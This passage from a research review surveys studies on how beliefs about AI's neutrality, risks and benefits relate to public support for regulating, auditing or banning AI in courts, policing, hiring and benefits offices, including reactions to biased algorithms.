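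For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,028 local elected officials in 2022 and 2023, each of whom judged a random selection of policies. Majorities supported rules to ensure AI systems are safe, robust and fair (72%), stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions (55%) and bias audits for AI used in employment decisions (52%). But more officials opposed a ban on police use of facial recognition than supported one.

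About half of the same officials had no definite view on how AI would affect bias and discrimination in their communities. When asked, 21% said they didn't know and 28% gave a neutral answer. The 72% who wanted safe and fair systems must therefore have included many officials without a definite view, so people who merely think bias is possible can apparently support fairness rules. This is an inference from separate totals, and some of the 72% may have cared more about safety.

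A 2020 poll for NetChoice, a technology industry group, came closer to asking doubters what they want. It asked what the government should do if there were concerns about bias in facial recognition. Only 17% chose a ban, and 83% chose working with providers to improve the tool. But the question was leading, because it made the alternative to a ban sound as if it had no downside and didn't offer the option of suspending the technology until it was fixed. The 83% figure therefore probably overstates support for leaving a biased system in use.

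Even so, the poll is compatible with the German survey. For example, if 30% of people who think facial recognition is biased wanted a ban, compared with 5% of people who think it is fair, the doubters would be six times as likely to want one, but 70% of them still would not. Kieslich and Lünich estimated how strongly belief and support are linked, which isn't enough to work out how many doubters want a ban.

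### Discrimination competes with other reasons to prohibit AI

Bias isn't the only reason for wanting a ban. Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, compared it with others in a conjoint experiment in 2019. The 932 participants in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China each saw five pairs of algorithms and chose which one in each pair should be prohibited. The descriptions varied in seven ways:

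- how much unemployment the algorithm risked
- who, if anyone, would gain jobs from it
- whether it collected personal data without consent
- how easy it was to explain
- how much it discriminated
- whether its choices were between things, or involved people
- the field in which people would use it

In real life, an algorithm that puts people out of work may also discriminate, and people who lose their jobs to it may be especially inclined to think it does. Ehret varied job loss and discrimination independently and found strong effects for both the economic features and the ethical ones, which include discrimination. The relative weight people gave each varied considerably between countries.

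This experiment is causal evidence that ethical faults affect which systems people would ban. But participants had to choose one algorithm from each pair to ban, even if they opposed all bans, so the experiment doesn't measure how many people want any ban at all. Participants also learned about the discrimination as a fact in a table, and people who only suspect that a real system is biased may react less strongly. The samples were small, averaging fewer than 200 people per country, and the Indian sample leaned towards educated men in cities.

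The economic result implies that people can believe AI is neutral and still want it banned. A warehouse worker may accept that a scheduling system treats everyone alike but want it prohibited because it will replace him. In courts and benefits offices, the same might be true of a clerk whose job the software would take, or a resident who doesn't want the local office to close.

Arguments about cost can also weaken support for a rule without changing anyone's mind about bias. In *Preferences over AI Regulation*, Gallego and Kuo used surveys in six countries between April and August 2024 to test arguments about AI's risks, the costs of regulation and the alternatives to government action. The surveys covered discrimination among other policy areas, and in most areas, arguments about the costs of regulation reduced support the most. A voter could therefore still believe that hiring software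 is biased but turn against an audit because she expects it to be expensive.

### Does seeing AI as risky have the same effect?

Many more studies measure beliefs about AI's risks than beliefs about its neutrality. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In all seven countries, people strongly agreed that AI requires regulation. Those who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly, as did those who knew more about it. Political ideology, trust in government and trust in technology firms made no significant difference.

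In a conjoint experiment, the same respondents chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or firms, and operated either nationally or internationally. Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen, a gap about four times as large as for either of the other two features. The preference for safety held for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. It was stronger among people who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally.

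These results measure perceived risk, which isn't the same as doubting that AI is neutral. A person who thinks AI is perfectly impartial may still fear that it will destroy jobs or escape human control. She would be in the high-risk group and might choose safety every time. Someone else may think that software discriminates in small ways but see no great danger in it. "Safety" was also a broad label, and no proposal offered a ban, an audit or a right of appeal. Lundgren and Tallberg give good evidence that worry leads people to want more caution, but only indirect evidence about what people who worry about bias want.

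Respondents in the experiment rated even the less popular features, such as putting innovation first, above the midpoint of the scale on average. Some form of regulation appeals to people who aren't especially worried about AI, so a fall in worry might change which rules people prefer more than whether they want any.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. People who saw more risk in AI tended to support bans and slowdowns more, while those with more trust in AI and AI companies tended to support restrictions less. The German survey also linked confidence in AI with opposition to strong rules. But the American survey covered restrictions on advanced AI in general, not on particular uses in courts or benefits offices, and the analysis did not separate trust in AI's fairness from trust in its other qualities.

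Americans who trusted the government were more supportive of restrictions, whereas Germans who trusted the police were less supportive of a ban. This is probably because the institutions had different roles. The German police would be using the facial recognition, so trusting them makes a ban seem less necessary. In the American survey, the government would be restraining AI companies, so trusting it makes restrictions seem more likely to work.

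Governments both use and regulate AI in courts and benefits offices. People who distrust the government may want a ban because they don't trust officials with the software, or may see little point in one because they don't trust officials to obey it. This may help explain why distrust of government doesn't consistently lead to support for one policy. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and support for AI regulation, although they asked about regulation in general and surveyed seven countries with very different governments.

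Another German survey complicates the finding that ideology doesn't matter. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023, while the facial-recognition survey was under way. Interviewers asked whether there should be legal requirements for AI. The answers depended strongly on people's political alignment, measured by voting intention, and on whether they thought the EU's regulation was appropriate, too strict or not strict enough.

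The two studies used different measures of politics, and a pattern within Germany could disappear in an average of seven countries. Cremaschi and colleagues also used a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers help predict which others, and set it up so that politics could influence opinions about AI but not the reverse. Neither study settles whether politics affects the link between beliefs about bias and support for rules, because neither focused on beliefs about bias. The German interviewers asked about AI's benefits, misinformation and loss of control, but not separately about discrimination.

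### Support for using AI and support for regulating it

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, found that a belief can increase support for using AI without reducing support for regulating it. In April and May 2021 they surveyed 3,524 American adults about AI in general and in six specific contexts, including predictive policing. People who thought AI would benefit them or society were more supportive of using it, but perceived benefit did not drive support for governing it.

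This result comes from a structural equation model, which estimates many relationships at once. The model allowed personal characteristics and cultural values to influence how beneficial people thought AI was, and all of these to influence support for its use and governance. The values included egalitarianism (a preference for more equality between groups defined by race, gender, wealth or power) and general scepticism about technology. Both were important drivers of attitudes to AI. The model assumed that perceived benefit affects support and not the other way round, so it can't rule out that people rate AI's benefits more highly because they already support it.

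A second survey covered 425 students who had just finished a graduate course in AI. Most had worked in computing or another technical field. They supported using AI more than the public did, but they were no more supportive of regulating it. So knowing more about AI doesn't necessarily shift both attitudes in the same direction.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured perceived benefit, not perceived objectivity. If the two beliefs work the same way, persuading people that AI is neutral would raise support for using it in courts without reducing support for audits or oversight. The German survey fits this pattern for testing and registration, but people with more trust in AI were less likely to want bans. Unlike testing or registration, a ban rules out the use itself.

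*Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology* reports an older British survey in which 70% of respondents supported police use of facial recognition and 55% agreed that the government should limit police use of it. Because these shares add up to 125%, at least 25% of respondents must have held both views. That means at least 45% of the people who wanted limits also supported police use.

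People also want humans involved for reasons that better technology wouldn't remove. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans whom they would rely on to read a medical scan if AI were proven to be more accurate than a human. Both AI and a human was the choice of 81%, while 14% wanted only a human and 3% only AI. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, saw this as a sign of distrust. It could also be a sensible preference for two checks, since a person may catch some of the AI's mistakes. The question was about accuracy in medicine, so applying the result to neutrality in courts is an inference.

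A Johns Hopkins University poll provides the strongest recent evidence that enthusiasm for AI and support for rules go together. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports that more than 73% of the 2,122 American adults polled wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices. About a third of respondents felt positive about AI, a third negative and a third mixed. Support for the right crossed party lines and included the people who view AI most positively. Christopher Honey, a neuroscientist at the university, said in a statement quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation that he and his colleagues were surprised that daily users wanted regulation too.

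AI enthusiasts can easily support a right to a human decision, because they can go on using the software while people who don't want it ask for a person. The rule would cost money, since benefits offices and courts would have to keep enough staff to meet the demand, and support might be lower in a poll that mentioned this. Liking AI is also a broader attitude than believing it is neutral. Still, if people who like AI see no conflict between using it and having this right, people who think it is neutral may not see one either.

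### How many believers must support a rule?

Even when a poll doesn't report how believers and doubters differ, simple arithmetic can sometimes show that some believers must support a rule. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 40% of people think AI can be neutral and 70% support a rule that restricts it. If all of the remaining 60% supported the rule, they would still account for only 60 of the 70 points. The other 10 must come from the believers, so at least a quarter of believers support the rule:

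(70 − 60) / 40 = 25%

In general, the minimum support among believers is total support minus the share of people who don't believe, with the result divided by the share who do. If the answer is negative, the minimum is zero. The calculation doesn't depend on why people hold their views, but it works only if both percentages describe the same group of people.

The minimum is not an estimate of the true figure. The same illustrative totals are consistent with very different relationships between belief and support:

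| If 40% believe and 70% support the rule | Support among believers | Support among doubters |
|---|---|---|
| Doubters support it as much as possible | 25% | 100% |
| Belief makes no difference | 70% | 70% |
| Believers support it as much as possible | 100% | 50% |

Overall totals can show that a popular rule's supporters include some people who believe AI is neutral, but not whether that belief affects support. The totals could be the same whether support among believers and doubters differed by 75 points or not at all.

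Applying the calculation to real polls requires combining separate surveys, so the results are rough. In YouGov's poll from around the start of April 2026, 32% of Americans trusted AI to make unbiased decisions. If the same was true of the people in the Johns Hopkins poll, the 68% who didn't trust AI, or weren't sure, could account for at most 68 of the 73 points of support for a right to a human. At least 5 points would have to come from people who trusted AI to be unbiased, so at least about one in six of them would have to support that right. The calculation gives no such minimum for regulation in general. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and all of them could have come from the 68%.

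The result is much stronger for letting AI decide alone. Rutgers found that fewer than one in ten American adults would let AI make final decisions on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. If 32% trust AI to be unbiased and fewer than 10% would let it decide alone, then over two-thirds of the people who trust it still want a human to supervise it. Some may think AI is fair but unreliable, and others may want someone to hold responsible.

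## When beliefs about AI change, does policy support change too?

Most studies of beliefs about AI and support for regulation compare people who already hold different beliefs, so they can't show what would happen if the same people changed their minds. A few experiments come closer. Researchers gave randomly chosen people new information about AI, or experience using it, and then measured what they wanted from government. Information changed people's views only modestly, and more on food stamps than on parole. None of the experiments changed only the belief that AI is neutral, and hardly any asked about specific rules, so most conclusions about perceived objectivity have to be inferred.

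### An algorithm as the boss

Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv ran their experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. In February 2023 they invited 2,375 American workers to do paid tasks, and 1,502 completed all three waves of surveys. The study appeared in the *British Journal of Political Science*, and King's College London summarizes it in *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*.

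The first wave looked like an ordinary survey on social issues. Along with answering unrelated questions, workers said how much they supported using a predictive algorithm instead of a human for decisions such as where to send police patrols, who should get parole and how to allocate food stamps. At the end, Margalit and Raviv offered them more work. One job, cataloguing short texts, paid $1, and the other, rating comments by their tone, paid $3 and supposedly suited people who were good at seeing the bigger picture. They wrote the offer so that workers would clearly prefer the better-paid job.

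Three days later, workers who accepted learned which job they had. Some read that an algorithm had judged their suitability, and others read that a member of staff had. Both this explanation and whether workers got the job they wanted were random. Everyone then did the same work, whatever their job was called.

Workers received the information through a task in which they read eight expert comments and rated each on a scale from very negative to very positive. Seven of the eight comments were favourable to AI for one group and unfavourable for another, while a comparison group read predictions about fashion. The one dissenting comment let the researchers check that workers were paying attention, and it gave anyone who wanted to ignore the other seven a comment that supported the opposite view. Workers then named the comment that had convinced them most and explained why.

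Four to seven days later, the researchers invited the workers to a survey that repeated the policy questions but appeared to be unrelated and from a different employer. Few workers would have guessed the connection, so a wish to please the researchers probably doesn't explain their answers.

Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to people's views on AI in public policy. The estimated effects on an index of those views ranged from 0.001 to 0.010, and none was statistically significant. Workers the algorithm had rejected for the better job didn't turn against AI in government either. Workers did notice the algorithm, though. Those under it were less satisfied with their assignment and put in less effort, and one complained that "an algorithm doesn't know me personally".

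Margalit and Raviv suggest that people may not connect a decision about their own work with how governments should make decisions, or that they may connect the two but base their views on what AI does to society as a whole. A third possibility is that people draw narrow lessons, so that a worker rejected by software might object to software in government hiring but not in school funding. Being refused a benefit is much closer to the policy question than losing a $2 bonus, so this result is weak evidence of what a claimant would conclude from a wrong decision.

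### What information changed

Reading mostly positive comments about AI increased workers' support for algorithms in public policy. Several days later, their support was about 0.04 points higher than that of workers who had read about fashion. Margalit and Raviv call the scale standardised, but a shift of 0.04 standard deviations would be too small to detect with 1,502 people. The scale probably has a shorter range, perhaps from 0 to 1, which would make the shift about four points on a 100-point scale.

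Answers to some individual questions changed more. Positive comments about AI made workers 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and negative comments made them 8 points less likely. A general change of mood doesn't explain this, since upbeat comments about fashion had no effect on support for AI. Reading about AI also didn't affect views on background checks for gun buyers or quotas for women on company boards.

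The researchers split the workers at the midpoint of their original views and found that positive comments raised support in both halves, including among sceptics. Negative comments lowered support among workers who had started out favourable, but had little effect on sceptics. Under motivated reasoning, sceptics would have accepted the criticism and dismissed the praise. The pattern held when the researchers left out the workers with the most extreme views, who had little room to move in one direction.

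Views shifted most on food stamps, homeless shelters and illegal construction. They barely shifted on parole or restraining orders, where support for AI had been lowest. That support had room to rise, so the limits of the scale can't explain why praise for AI had so little effect there. Enforcement against illegal construction is also punitive, but the question was about where to send more staff, not which person to penalise. This pattern fits Raviv's earlier finding that people resist AI most when it judges individuals.

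A government could therefore probably persuade people to accept AI in a benefits office more easily than at a parole hearing. The experiment directly tests whether information changes support for using AI, but not for regulating it, because workers chose between algorithms and humans and did not consider audits, appeals or human oversight.

### Accuracy persuaded more people than neutrality did

Workers' choices of the most convincing comment are this experiment's most direct evidence on objectivity. Among those who read mostly positive comments, 26% chose one about AI's accuracy and 21% chose one about safety at work. Two comments argued for AI's objectivity. Only 7% chose the one in which an expert suggested that AI might judge more consistently than humans, who can be emotional or tired, and 6% chose the one in which an expert contrasted AI's reliability with people's tendency to let irrelevant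 things such as their mood affect them. Together, the two drew about as many workers as a single comment would have if all eight had been equally convincing (about 12%).

Bias was more persuasive as an argument against AI than as an argument for it. Among workers who read mostly negative comments, 25.5% named racial discrimination and unfairness as the most persuasive point, the most common answer. In one of these comments, an expert explained that a system can leave out race and still discriminate, because it considers things associated with race, such as living in a poor neighbourhood. The Dutch student-grant score had the same problem. Another 23% chose the use of group data to make decisions about individuals.

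The claim that AI is consistent may not have persuaded people because they already believed it. In the 2026 survey by Vijayakumar and colleagues, respondents already placed AI close to the "reason" end of a scale from feeling to reason. Hearing that software has no moods won't change someone's mind about food stamps if she already assumes it, but she may not know that such software can still discriminate.

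This evidence is limited because workers reported what convinced them after reading all eight comments, and people aren't always right about what changed their minds. The researchers randomised the overall tone, not the individual comments, so the study can't isolate any one comment's effect. The positive comments as a whole also had a stronger effect than the negative ones, so the results don't show that attacks on AI's neutrality move opinion more than praise does. But the preference for accuracy over neutrality matches the American court experiments, in which beliefs about a decision-maker's accuracy seemed to matter more than equal treatment. If people came to think AI was more neutral but no more accurate, support for using it would probably rise only a little.

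### When people misread the evidence

The sceptics in Margalit and Raviv's study took in information they might have preferred to ignore, but German research points the other way. In *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, Hemesath and Tepe (2025) tested whether people's existing attitudes affect how well they read simple statistics about AI.

In one of their cases, respondents learned that a prisoner's early release depended on a forecast of whether he would reoffend. They then saw how often favourable forecasts had turned out right and wrong. One version showed them the figures below, except for the last column.

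| Who made the forecast | Correct (no reoffending) | Wrong (reoffended) | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric experts | 348 | 98 | 78% |
| AI program | 202 | 41 | 83% |

Respondents had to say which method was more reliable. The AI program was, but respondents could see this only by comparing each method's successes with its own failures. The experts looked better at a glance because they made more correct forecasts, 348 against the program's 202. Someone who distrusts AI can stop there because that is the answer she expected, while someone who likes AI has a reason to check further.

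Other respondents saw the same figures swapped, so that the experts were more reliable. Two more groups saw the two sets of figures under neutral names, "Procedure A" and "Procedure B". These two groups' answers show how well people do the arithmetic when they have no stake in the result.

The researchers used this design for three cases. In the first study, 1,692 Germans compared satisfaction with parking permits issued by clerks and by AI. In the second, 2,464 compared conventional cars with self-driving ones, and the two kinds of reoffending forecast. The task was hard, with people right 52% of the time on permits, 66% on cars and 61% on reoffending, when guessing would have produced 50%.

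Before the task, Hemesath and Tepe measured general attitudes to AI with statements such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister". These attitudes distorted answers in all three cases. On parking permits, compared with people who saw neutral names, people were about 20 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it strongly matched their attitudes, and more than 20 points less likely when it strongly contradicted them. The results for cars were similar. On reoffending, people did worse when the figures were unwelcome, but not significantly better when they were welcome.

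Wanting stricter regulation of AI mattered much less. It had no significant effect on how people read the figures about permits, and the researchers advise caution about a slight effect for cars. The only clear distortion was on reoffending, where people were up to 15 points less likely to answer correctly when the figures contradicted their views on regulation. Hemesath and Tepe suspect that attitudes to crime and trust in the justice system may play a part, but they didn't measure either.

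The researchers measured views on regulation with a single statement, that the government should regulate AI more strictly, because answers to the various statements they had asked about were not consistent enough to combine. When they instead used the statement that each person should judge AI's benefits and drawbacks for themselves, the distortion on reoffending was stronger. Views on regulation may therefore matter more than the main result implies.

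In the same data, liking AI was only loosely connected to wanting to restrain it. The correlation between positive attitudes to AI and support for stricter regulation was −0.15, where −1 would mean the two always moved in opposite directions. For negative attitudes, the correlation was 0.31.

None of the attitude statements was about favouritism or prejudice, so the experiments are only indirect evidence on perceived objectivity. They do suggest that people with strong feelings about AI may read a bias audit as confirming what they already thought, since an audit's main result is often a comparison of error rates between groups, much like the table above. A government that publishes a good audit might reassure people who were already comfortable with AI and leave the rest as worried as before.

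The German and American studies examined different steps, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Hemesath and Tepe tested whether people could tell which side the figures favoured, not whether their views of AI changed afterwards. Margalit and Raviv gave people plain sentences, which are harder to misread than a table, and measured their attitudes days later. A sceptic could misjudge a table of forecasts and still find an expert's remark about accuracy persuasive. The average effect Margalit and Raviv found was also modest enough that many workers may not have changed their attitudes at all.

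Ignoring unwelcome figures can be rational. Hemesath and Tepe point out that people may give a table less weight because they don't entirely trust its source. They suggest an experiment that varies who supplies the figures, for example an independent scientific body or a partisan think tank. This would be especially useful for audits, since it would show how much the auditor's reputation matters.

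### Describing the algorithm's data

A short description can change people's preferences even if it contains no statistics they could misread. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples in six countries. Participants chose between a human and an algorithm for ten decisions, most of them involving serious risks. In every country, a strong majority preferred the human.

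A brief description of the human's expertise increased the majority by three percentage points, and a brief description of the data behind the algorithm reduced it by 11 points. Both descriptions together reduced it by eight points, the sum of their separate effects, so neither seems to have changed how people responded to the other.

An 11-point effect is large for these studies, but it would still leave a majority of, say, 70% at 59%. Kaiser and colleagues call the effect of information relatively modest. In an earlier study, *Do people like algorithms*, Sunstein and Reisch also found a large shift towards the algorithm when people learned about its data, but they called their findings highly preliminary. Without information, though, people in that study were about evenly divided. The direction of the effect therefore looks more reliable than the initial split.

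Describing an algorithm's data tells people about its competence. It may also make the algorithm seem more impartial, since people who rely on the machine heuristic could take "based on data" to mean "free of opinion". The published summary doesn't separate these possibilities, so the six-country result directly tests how information affects people's preference between decision-makers, but is only indirect evidence about perceived neutrality or support for regulation.

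People who had good past experiences with algorithms tended to prefer the algorithm once they knew about its data, reversing the usual preference for humans. But those experiences may not have caused the preference. Margalit and Raviv assigned good and bad experiences at random and found no change in policy views. People who already like algorithms may remember their encounters with them more fondly.

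Longer exposure to information may change opinion more. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, ran a deliberative poll, in which members of the public learn about an issue and discuss it before giving their opinion again. The poll had a control group and covered using AI to place refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole. After learning about these uses, participants were more supportive overall. That result is an average over three different decisions, so it doesn't contradict the finding that eight short comments barely changed opinion on parole. Views on parole could have stayed the same while support for the other two uses rose, or discussion may have changed views on parole when the comments did not.

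### Using ChatGPT and wanting fewer limits

Only one of these experiments directly measured support for restricting AI after changing people's experience of it. For *Rage Against the Machine* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), the polling company YouGov recruited 1,041 working-age adults in Britain who had ChatGPT accounts. In July 2023, everyone did three office-style tasks. They improved a rude and badly spelled email, judged two opposing texts about a universal basic income, and answered questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

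| Share agreeing that... | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| People like them are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% |

Haslberger and colleagues predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more negative about AI, but it made them more positive. Support for limits fell by 8.3 points, though a clear majority still wanted them.

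The ChatGPT users supported state-funded training more than the other group did, by 0.21 on a five-point scale, and placed themselves slightly further to the left, so they didn't want less from government in general. They were no more afraid of losing their own jobs. The researchers think people who expected to gain from AI were concerned for those who might lose. The published version, *Rage against the machine* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025), emphasizes the support for training most. A good experience with AI may lead people to want fewer limits on the technology and more help for the people it displaces.

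This seems to conflict with the survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, in which people who saw more benefit in AI were no less supportive of governing it. The wording may explain the difference. A limit on "some forms of AI" sounds closer to a partial ban than to an audit, and in the German facial-recognition survey, people who trusted AI more supported a ban less but supported testing and registration about as much. If so, using ChatGPT might have left support for audits or appeals unchanged, but Haslberger and colleagues didn't ask about either.

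It is also unclear why using ChatGPT changed people's views when having an algorithm as a boss did not. Control is a plausible explanation, since the British participants gave ChatGPT instructions and could ignore its answers, whereas the American workers had a decision imposed on them. The survey questions also differed. A good experience using ChatGPT for an email could easily affect answers to a vague question about AI, but it has little to do with parole. Delay doesn't explain the difference, because Margalit and Raviv found no effect of the algorithmic boss even straight after the task.

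The experiment is only remotely connected to neutrality, because the tasks showed people that ChatGPT was useful but not whether it was fair. All participants were account holders, about two-thirds of them men, and they answered the policy questions in the same survey, which typically took 28 minutes. University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* (2025) adds that in mid-2023 such tools were new and not yet part of most workplaces. A similar experiment today would reach people with much more settled impressions of them.

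### What happened in Switzerland as AI spread

The experiments gave people seven favourable comments out of eight, or half an hour with a helpful chatbot, which isn't how people encounter AI in ordinary life. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, asked the same questions of 1,514 Swiss adults in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, before and after ChatGPT's launch. The questions covered seven decisions, including loans, hiring and the release of prisoners.

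Support for letting AI make decisions fell. Averaged over the seven decisions, the share of respondents who found it "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. The share who found it definitely acceptable fell for all seven, including prisoner release. Respondents also chose the best way to make each decision, which is close to choosing a rule.

| Best way to decide | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
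|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 8% | 7% |
| AI decides, a human checks | 30% | 26% |
| A human decides with advice from AI | 42% | 41% |
| A human alone, without AI | 18% | 26% |

Most people still wanted humans and AI to work together. But fewer wanted a human to oversee an AI's decision, and support for the option that amounts to a ban rose eight points. By 2023, about 40% wanted only humans involved in the most serious decisions, such as releasing prisoners and ending medical treatment.

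Using ChatGPT had the opposite effect on the British sample. One reason for the difference may be that much of the Swiss public had learned about ChatGPT second-hand. By the second survey, 96% had heard of it but only 45% had tried it. Swiss people with university degrees kept roughly the same views, while those with less education became more critical. A sample of account holders, most of them graduates, would therefore probably have missed much of the decline.

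The Swiss surveys can't show what caused the change, because they used two separate samples of the public and lacked a comparison group that hadn't experienced the AI boom. Baumann and colleagues also didn't ask whether AI seemed neutral, so the decline could reflect worries about reliability, jobs or losing control. Still, the decline is evidence against the idea that resistance fades as people become familiar with the technology.

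Paying more attention to AI doesn't reliably change support for rules either. Cremaschi and colleagues found that Germans who were interested in AI and looked for information about it were more aware of the EU's rules, but this awareness didn't lead directly to support for legal requirements.

### What carries over into policy, and for how long

New information seems to change policy preferences most when it addresses people's main objection. Most people probably don't have a firm view on who should decide where to send building inspectors, so evidence that AI is accurate can persuade them to support using it. The same evidence doesn't address the objection of someone who opposes automated parole because they think every case is different. If so, a change in beliefs about neutrality would matter most to people whose main complaint is bias, who seem to be a minority of those who oppose automated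 parole.

It also matters whether a belief has changed or has only come to mind. Stoeckel's hiring experiment shifted people's worries about bias by changing the order of the questions, which shows that some reported beliefs are easy to move briefly. Hemesath and Tepe and Haslberger and colleagues measured their outcomes within a single survey, so their results could include such momentary reactions. Margalit and Raviv's results are harder to dismiss as momentary, since the effect of the comments lasted four to seven days and appeared in a survey that seemed to come from someone else.

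None of these experiments clearly tracked the same people for more than a week. The Swiss surveys cover 17 months but involve different people. Together they provide no evidence on whether people who change their minds about AI keep their new views through months of contrary news, or through a real scandal, which is likely to be more vivid than eight comments. Margalit has called the public's openness an opportunity, "perhaps only a temporary one", because people may become less willing to learn from evidence once political parties take sides.

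## What happens to public support when an algorithm turns out to be biased?

People are usually less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. But they lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after a mistake, and hearing about one failed system makes them expect others to fail. So there is some evidence for two opposite predictions about scandals. One is that belief in AI's neutrality softens the backlash, because unequal outcomes look less like prejudice when a machine produces them. The other is that this belief makes the backlash worse, because people who expected impartiality feel misled. Researchers have mostly measured outrage, blame and expectations of further mistakes, so the effect on support for regulation usually has to be inferred.

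### Less anger at a biased algorithm

Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that people are less likely to see a racial or gender disparity as biased when an algorithm made the decisions than when humans did. People thought an algorithm probably treats everyone equally because it ignores individual characteristics and applies its rules blindly. This belief, which is very close to perceived objectivity, led them to endorse stereotypes that fuel discrimination and made them less willing to act against potentially discriminatory outcomes. Members of stigmatised groups also saw less bias in the algorithm's decisions.

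Being sure that a selection process was fair leads quite naturally to stereotypes, because someone who sees that it picked few women may then conclude that the women were weaker candidates.

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) makes that conclusion harder to draw. Participants read about AeonTech, an invented software company that hired almost no women. In the story, an external audit traced this to the first stage of hiring, where either an algorithm or a human-resources specialist gave every application one to five stars and systematically gave women fewer. The researchers based the story on a tool that Amazon developed and then scrapped. The ratings below come from three separate studies.

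| Average agreement, from 0 to 100 | Algorithm | Human specialist | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| It/the specialist discriminated | 80 | 89 | 230 |
| It/the specialist was prejudiced | 54 | 72 | 230 |
| It/the specialist was objective | 51 | 25 | 230 |
| I am outraged by the discrimination | 61 | 73 | 770 |
| The company is liable for intentional discrimination | 49 | 67 | 225 (all men) |

Participants recognised that the algorithm had discriminated, but rated it twice as objective as a person who had done the same thing. The ratings measured whether participants saw the decision-maker as data-driven, reliant on facts and unaffected by personal opinions. An algorithm can be all of these and still mark women down, so the participants weren't necessarily inconsistent.

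The difference in outrage was not significant among the first 240 participants and became clear only after the researchers recruited several hundred more. Five further studies of race, age and gender discrimination found the same difference, ranging from 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations. It was smallest in the largest sample, about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the British population, so it is probably small among the general public. In that sample, the difference was clear among men but only marginal among women, the group discriminated against.

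Less outrage may not mean less demand for a remedy. The researchers also surveyed 155 workers at Norwegian technology firms, who imagined that their own company's recruiter or algorithm had penalised women. They were slightly less outraged by the algorithm, but support for discarding it did not differ significantly from support for firing the recruiter. Nor did support differ significantly for a public apology, an internal audit or efforts to hire more women. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly testing support for a safeguard after bias is discovered, but the sample was small and the questions were about measures for one company to take, not laws.

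Bigman and colleagues think people are less angry at biased algorithms than at biased humans because they don't believe software dislikes anyone. To test this, they told some participants who had written the algorithm. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 5.85 for a human recruiter and 5.52 for an algorithm of unknown origin. It was 5.83 when the programmers worked for a firm known for its hostility to women, and only 4.96 when they worked for a firm that women had founded and that paid men and women equally. So people were about as outraged by the algorithm as by the human once they could connect it to someone prejudiced. Journalists who investigate a scandal often look for this sort of connection.

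Other results fit the explanation less well. When the researchers described an algorithm as forming tastes and opinions like a human, participants thought it more prejudiced but were no more outraged. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 participants, who saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. RAND's American experiment on hiring and unemployment benefits found no consistent difference in perceived bias. Whether people believe that software has no prejudices seems to depend heavily on the scenario they read.

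### Officials still get the blame

Any protection from outrage that the algorithm enjoys may not extend to the organisation that uses it. In another study by Bigman and colleagues, 458 participants rated their outrage at AeonTech before and after learning about the discrimination. At first they were angrier at the company if it used an algorithm (24 out of 100) than if it used a human specialist (11), apparently because they disliked software screening people. Afterwards, the ratings were 65 and 60, and the difference was not significant.

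When other participants compared two companies side by side, they judged the one with the discriminatory algorithm a little less harshly. But they also gave a company less credit when its algorithm produced a more equal outcome than other companies had. If voters treat governments the same way, an office that adopts an algorithm would face suspicion at the start and get less praise for any bias the algorithm removes.

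The result for legal liability also needs careful interpretation, because participants read that the women were suing for *intentional* discrimination. Those who thought software has no intentions therefore had a reason, under the law as described, to find the company less liable. Many kinds of discrimination, including the indirect kind in the Dutch student-grant case, don't require intent.

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether using an algorithm's advice reduces the blame on a public official. In 2021 they asked 2,765 Americans about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. Some participants read that the judge had decided alone, and others read that the judge had followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

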